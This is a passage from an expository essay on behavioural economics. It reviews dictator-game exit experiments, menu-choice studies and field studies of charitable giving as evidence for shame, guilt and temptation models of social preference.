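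If all the guilt in the 1999 distribution were about disappointing the recipient, everyone with β above 0.1 would leave for $9, including the 30 percent with β = 0.25, who would keep the $10 if they stayed. That is 70 percent of dictators, more than twice the share who left. Givers left more often than non-givers (17 of 43 against 3 of 18), as this account implies, but it also implies that every giver would leave. The 26 givers who stayed either cared about the recipient's money or didn't feel enough pressure to pay a dollar to escape it.

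The private game also tests Noor and Ren's theory that people avoid requests because of private guilt. In their worked example, a person gets 7 from facing the collector. Leaving with $9 gives the person 4.5 in temptation plus the rightness the person assigns to (9,0). The person assigns 3 to (10,0), and would leave if they assigned at least 2.5 to (9,0). This calculation does not depend on what the recipient knows, so the theory predicts that the same person would also leave the private game. The single exit suggests that private guilt does not explain most exits, at least in a laboratory with $10 at stake.

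### How much people pay to leave

A single offer of $9 identifies only people for whom the request is at least as bad as losing a dollar. *Is generosity involuntary?* (Broberg, Ellingsen and Johannesson, 2007) instead measured each dictator's exit price, the smallest payment the dictator would accept to leave the game. The mean was 82 percent of the amount to be divided, and only 36 percent of subjects had an exit price that selfish or social preferences allow. The other 64 percent would have accepted less than the full amount, almost twice the share who left for $9 in the Carnegie Mellon experiments. Counting the people who pay a dollar to leave therefore understates how many would rather not be asked, as the calculations with mixed motives implied.

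We can also put a lower bound on how much these people dislike the choice, on average. If the 36 percent all had exit prices of at least 100 percent, the other 64 percent had an average exit price of at most 72 percent, or $7.20 for a $10 game. Under Fehr–Schmidt utility, no one's exit price would be below $10.

Naming a price is harder than choosing between two options, and someone who misunderstands the question may name a low price. Broberg and colleagues' 64 percent is therefore less reliable than Dana and colleagues' 33 percent, although both results are evidence that some people avoid the choice itself.

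### Who leaves and who stays

In *Sorting, Prices, and Social Preferences* (Lazear, Malmendier and Weber, 2006), dictators could either divide 10 dollars or euros, or leave with the full 10 without the recipient learning of the game. In the Fehr–Schmidt model, a dictator with β below 1/2 is indifferent because they keep everything either way, while one with β above 1/2 strictly prefers to play and share. Under this model, a free exit should therefore not change how many people give.

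| Place | Gave something, no exit | Gave something, free exit | Average gift, no exit | Average gift, free exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barcelona | 60% | 28% | €1.87 | €0.58 |
| Berkeley | 64% | 38% | $2.00 | $1.21 |
| Pittsburgh | 74% | 30% | $2.68 | $1.19 |

The share fell by about half. In Barcelona and Berkeley, 168 dictators each faced one of the two conditions. In Pittsburgh, 94 dictators faced both, so differences between groups of people can't explain the fall there. But everyone made the decisions in the same order, and Lazear and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out an order effect.

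Estimates from the Barcelona and Berkeley data suggest that about a third of people never share, a third share willingly, and a third share only if they can't avoid the request. This last group, the reluctant sharers, violates strategic rationality. They give when they face the game, so they must like some allocation with a gift at least as much as (10,0), yet they choose the menu that contains only (10,0).

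Many people who take a free exit give generously when they can't leave. The free exit reduced the share of gifts between 4 and 5 by about 12 percentage points and the share between 3 and 4 by 10, the two largest drops at any level of giving. The size of a gift is therefore a poor guide to whether the giver was glad to be asked.

In Pittsburgh, Lazear and colleagues then kept the exit payment at $10 and raised the amount in the game. Someone who is selfish or has Fehr–Schmidt preferences should play whenever the game contains more than $10. Some reluctant sharers did return for a small increase, but those who had given the most returned only for large ones. Small subsidies therefore brought in mainly people who gave little or nothing, and the average gift among those who played fell. In a pilot session, almost everyone played once the game contained about $13.

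This ordering of the reluctant sharers helps narrow down Saito's model of shame. In his formula with square-root utility, no pride and σ = 0.6, a dictator with w = 2 gives $3.90 out of $10, would leave for an unseen $10, and would return if the game contained $10.40. A dictator with w = 4 gives only $1.38 but needs $11.64 to return. If people differed mainly in selfishness (w), the more generous dictator would be easier to bring back, contrary to the data.

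Differences in shame (σ) produce the right order. If we keep w at 4 and raise σ to 1.5, the gift rises to $2.81 and the amount needed to bring the dictator back rises to $15.46. The data suggest that reluctant sharers who give more do so largely because they are more ashamed of refusing. This is compatible with Saito's explanation of who leaves for $9, which treats selfishness and shame as unrelated across people, but his examples vary only w.

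Lazear and colleagues also ran a version in which the game paid less than the exit. Few people played, and those who did gave significantly more than dictators in the ordinary game. Their choices don't violate strategic rationality. They may have Fehr–Schmidt preferences, since someone with β = 0.6 would pay up to $2.50 for the chance to divide $10 equally, or they may enjoy giving.

### When the recipient was kind or unkind first

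In another experiment at Berkeley, with 192 pairs, the future recipient decided whether to share $2 equally with the future dictator or keep it all, before either knew that a $10 game would follow. Dictators who had received a dollar gave $2.39 on average if they had to play and $1.71 if they could leave for free. Many people who would return a kindness if they had to choose still preferred to avoid the choice. The proportional fall was slightly smaller than without the first stage, but not significantly so.

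Some dictators did the opposite. When leaving was free, 20 percent of those who had received nothing played the game and gave nothing, compared with 3 percent of those who had received a dollar. The dictators who played and gave nothing could have left with the same $10 without the recipient ever knowing. Lazear and colleagues call them spiteful non-sharers, since playing was the only way to let the recipient know that they had refused to share.

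In Dillenberger and Sadowski's model, nobody does this except out of indifference. If {(10,0)} is the person's favourite singleton, the left half of set betweenness requires that singleton to be at least as good as any larger menu containing it. The spiteful person prefers the larger menu, even though they then choose (10,0) from it. Hashidate's model allows this, because a person with a negative σ enjoys leaving the recipient below the reference point.

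### Avoiding requests outside the laboratory

The wish to avoid a request also appears outside dictator games. Dana and colleagues describe a 1973 study by Samuel Gaertner in which a man whose accent suggested he was African American phoned white liberals and conservatives. He said he had dialled a wrong number with his last dime and asked them to call a tow truck. Liberals were more likely to help once he had asked, but also more likely to hang up before he could.

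DellaVigna, List and Malmendier (2012), in *Testing for Altruism and Social Pressure in Charitable Giving*, tested the same behaviour with door-to-door fundraising. Some households got no warning. Others found a flyer on the doorknob with the exact time of the visit, and some flyers also had a box to tick if the household did not want to be disturbed. The AEA RCT Registry entry *The Impact of Social Pressure on Charitable Giving in the United States* lists 3,166 households without a flyer, 3,432 with a plain flyer and 1,070 with the box.

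In the working-paper version, DellaVigna and colleagues report that the flyer reduced the share of households that opened the door by 10 to 25 percent. The flyer with the box reduced giving by 30 percent, mostly through fewer donations under $10. If all donors had been glad to give, the warning would have helped them be at home.

But a warning also lets people save time. A household that would happily give $5 may not think the visit is worth staying home for. This would reduce small gifts even if no one felt shame, so the fall in giving is weaker evidence against strategic rationality than an exit from a dictator game, where leaving saved no time.

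In the published version, DellaVigna and colleagues fit a model of altruism and social pressure to the data and estimate that saying no costs $3.80 for a charity in the household's own state and $1.40 for one elsewhere. This difference is harder to explain by time, because answering the door takes as long in both cases. A shame model can explain it if people think it is more right to support the local charity, because the norm then ranks refusing that charity further below giving to it.

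### Choosing between menus

Exit experiments only compare a game with a single allocation. They are good at detecting people who dislike being asked, but they can't distinguish an altruist from a proud person who enjoys turning down the selfish option, because both stay in the game. Choices between two menus that differ by one option can tell them apart.

*Impure motivations in social preferences*, by Yosuke Hashidate, Tetsuya Kawamura, Fabrice Le Lec, Yusuke Osaki and Benoît Tarroux (2024), is the most direct test of this kind. Participants in France and Japan chose between menus of ways to divide money between themselves and another participant. The experimenters also varied how public the later choice from the menu would be.

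In their model, a preference for the smaller menu indicates a negative motive such as guilt, and a preference for the larger one a positive motive such as pride. The menu {(10,0), (6,4)} from the earlier examples shows how such a comparison works and which axiom each answer violates:

| How the person ranks the menus | Likely motive | Axiom violated |
|---|---|---|
| {(10,0), (6,4)} is as good as the better singleton | Only the allocation matters | None |
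| {(10,0)} is better than {(10,0), (6,4)} | Shame about keeping the money | Strategic rationality |
| {(6,4)} is better than {(10,0), (6,4)} | Temptation to keep the money | Strategic rationality |
| {(10,0), (6,4)} is better than either singleton | Pride or warm glow | Strategic rationality and set betweenness |

Subjects in both countries clearly violated strategic rationality. Motives other than concern for the allocation itself substantially affected which menus they preferred, and the results suggest that negative motives outweigh positive ones. This is consistent with the exit experiments, but it is stronger evidence on the balance between the motives, because menu choices can also reveal pride.

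Positive motives matter for the theory even if they are weaker, because the models of shame and temptation don't allow anyone to prefer the union of two menus to each menu alone. Saito's model and Evren and Minardi's model do, so the results favour a theory that allows both positive and negative motives.

Shame and temptation both make people prefer smaller menus, so the size of the preferred menu is not enough to identify the emotion. Some people may also want fewer options because they dislike deciding, or more options because they like having a choice, regardless of how the options affect anyone else. Varying publicity helps with this last problem, because shame should grow with the audience, while a general dislike of deciding should not depend on whether the other participant sees the choice. A preference for the smaller menu that persists when the choice is private could come from guilt,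 temptation or a dislike of deciding.

### Giving when nobody can see

Koch and Normann (2006), in *Giving in Dictator Games*, found that dictators gave almost the same amount whether or not the recipient knew that anyone had money to divide. This suggests that shame in front of the recipient doesn't explain most giving.

The design first kept the experimenters from observing individual choices. Each dictator at Royal Holloway received an envelope with ten £1 coins and ten metal discs of the same size and weight, and returned any ten of the twenty. A few envelopes held only discs from the start, so an envelope returned without coins did not prove that someone had been selfish. A participant chosen as monitor, not the experimenters, opened the envelopes. The coins then went by post to people picked at random from UK phone directories. In one treatment the letter included the instructions,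 so the recipient knew what the dictator could have given, while in the other it contained only the money.

| Recipient receives | Dictators | Gave nothing | Average gift |
|---|---|---|---|
| The money and the instructions | 36 | 58% | 10.3% |
| Only the money | 36 | 64% | 9.4% |

Koch and Normann conclude that other people's perceptions don't matter once choices are completely anonymous, and that models don't need a term for other people's judgement. The second row shows that the selfishness axiom in Dillenberger and Sadowski's 2009 version doesn't describe everyone. More than a third of these dictators gave money to a stranger who would never learn where it came from, and the experimenters couldn't trace the gift either. The 2012 version allows this by letting the private ranking depend on both payoffs. The Fehr–Schmidt function also allows private giving, but because it is linear it predicts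 that givers send half the money, and these givers sent about a quarter on average.

The evidence that audiences don't matter is weaker. With 36 dictators in each treatment, the 95 percent interval for the difference in the share of givers runs from about 17 points lower to 28 points higher when recipients know, so the data don't rule out a moderate effect of shame. In Dana and colleagues' study, gifts also did not differ significantly between the private and ordinary games, although exits did. People's gifts vary so much that small samples can miss a motive that shows up when people are directly offered the chance to leave.

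The two experiments also differ in that Koch and Normann hid choices from the experimenter and Dana and colleagues did not. That alone seems to remove much of the giving, since dictators in both of Koch and Normann's treatments gave about 10 percent, compared with the 20 percent that Fehr and Charness report as typical in dictator games. Dictators seem to treat the experimenter as an observer, although Dillenberger and Sadowski do not. In the published version of their paper, Koch and Normann (2008) draw a milder conclusion, that about half of the giving in dictator experiments is internally motivated.

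The recent study of 20 countries that attributed generosity to guilt is also evidence against shame as a motive. *Does guilt encourage us to be more generous?*, from the Toulouse School of Economics, reports that nearly 8,000 participants chose between an option that was best for them but worse for a stranger and one that was equally good for both but cost them slightly more. Some could avoid learning how their choice would affect the stranger, and some made their choice in public. Participants were more generous when they had the information than when they could avoid it, but being seen by strangers made almost no difference.

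This is hard to reconcile with a theory in which shame drives most giving. But it doesn't directly contradict the exit results, because participants could not pay to keep the stranger from finding out that there had been a choice.

### Confusion and the wish to please the experimenter

Some dictators may leave because they misunderstand the offer, or because they think the experimenter would not have offered $9 unless some people were supposed to take it. Dictators with either reason should also leave the private game, where the offer was the same. Dana and colleagues designed that game partly to rule out the possibility that dictators leave just to please the experimenter, avoid responsibility, or have fewer options.

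The private game controls for confusion better than for the wish to please the experimenter. Leaving has an obvious purpose in the ordinary game but not in the private one, so a dictator trying to guess the hypothesis has less to go on in the private game. Lazear and colleagues' results with different prices provide some independent evidence that dictators are not just taking whatever the experimenter offers, because the dictators responded to the amount in the game, and their responses depended on how much they had given before.

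Demand effects could also explain the giving. Dictators may give because giving is the only thing to do in a dictator game, which would explain why gifts fall in taking games. A 2012 discussion paper from Jena, also called *Giving in Dictator Games*, tested this interpretation and found evidence that dictators give to compensate recipients for their weak position in the game. Leaving doesn't strengthen the recipient's position, so people with this motive have no reason to leave and may be among the givers who stayed.

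### Signalling to others and to oneself

People may also avoid a choice because of what it would reveal about them. If they want others to think well of them, their motive is close to the one in the shame models, with the recipient's opinion in place of a norm. If they want to think well of themselves, they may avoid the choice even when nobody would see it, because they would have to admit to themselves that they are selfish.

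Grossman reports two experiments on this second motive. Participants could find out how their decision would affect someone else's payoff. Many looked up the information after deciding but not before, and some paid not to have it.

Paying to stay ignorant is as inconsistent with a preference over allocations as paying to leave a game. Suppose there are two equally likely cases. In the first, taking $6 leaves the other person with $1, and taking $5 leaves them with $5. In the second, taking $6 leaves them with $5, and taking $5 leaves them with $1. Someone with β = 0.6 who knows which case applies takes $5 in the first and $6 in the second, which gives utilities of 5 and 5.4, an average of 5.2. Without the information, their best choice is to take $6, which gives an average utility of 4.2. They should therefore be willing to pay for the information and should never avoid it. Avoiding it contradicts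 the assumption that only payoffs matter, but doesn't involve strategic rationality, since the allocations on offer stay the same.

*Identity as Self-Image* (Bénabou and Henkel, 2025) includes information avoidance and decision avoidance among the behaviours that a concern for self-image can produce. But self-image does not fully explain the dictator game results, because dictators know that they left, whatever the recipient knows. If they see leaving as a good enough excuse, it should work in the private game too, and if they see it as selfish, they should be reluctant to leave either game. Neither possibility explains why 4 percent left the private game and 43 percent left the other.

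Lazear and colleagues point out that if leaving feels like an admission of selfishness, their experiments underestimate how many people share reluctantly. Someone who would prefer not to be asked to share may still not want to be the kind of person who avoids being asked. A choice between menus therefore measures what the person would pay to avoid the request minus what they would pay not to be someone who avoids it. Only an experiment that sometimes removes the request without giving them a choice could separate the two amounts.

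It is puzzling that people care about the opinion of a stranger who will never know who they are. Dana and colleagues think the concern is more automatic than reflective, and borrow an example from Jon Elster, who noted that most people would not pick their noses in view of a passing train. Wolff (2025), in *Self-Image, Self-Signaling, and the Socially Adapted Mind*, similarly argues that what looks like signalling to oneself in the laboratory comes from a psychology adapted to everyday life, where other people usually do find out. If this is right, dictators who pay a dollar to leave are protecting themselves from a loss of reputation that could not have happened, and the exit price measures a habit that may be stronger where reputation is at stake.
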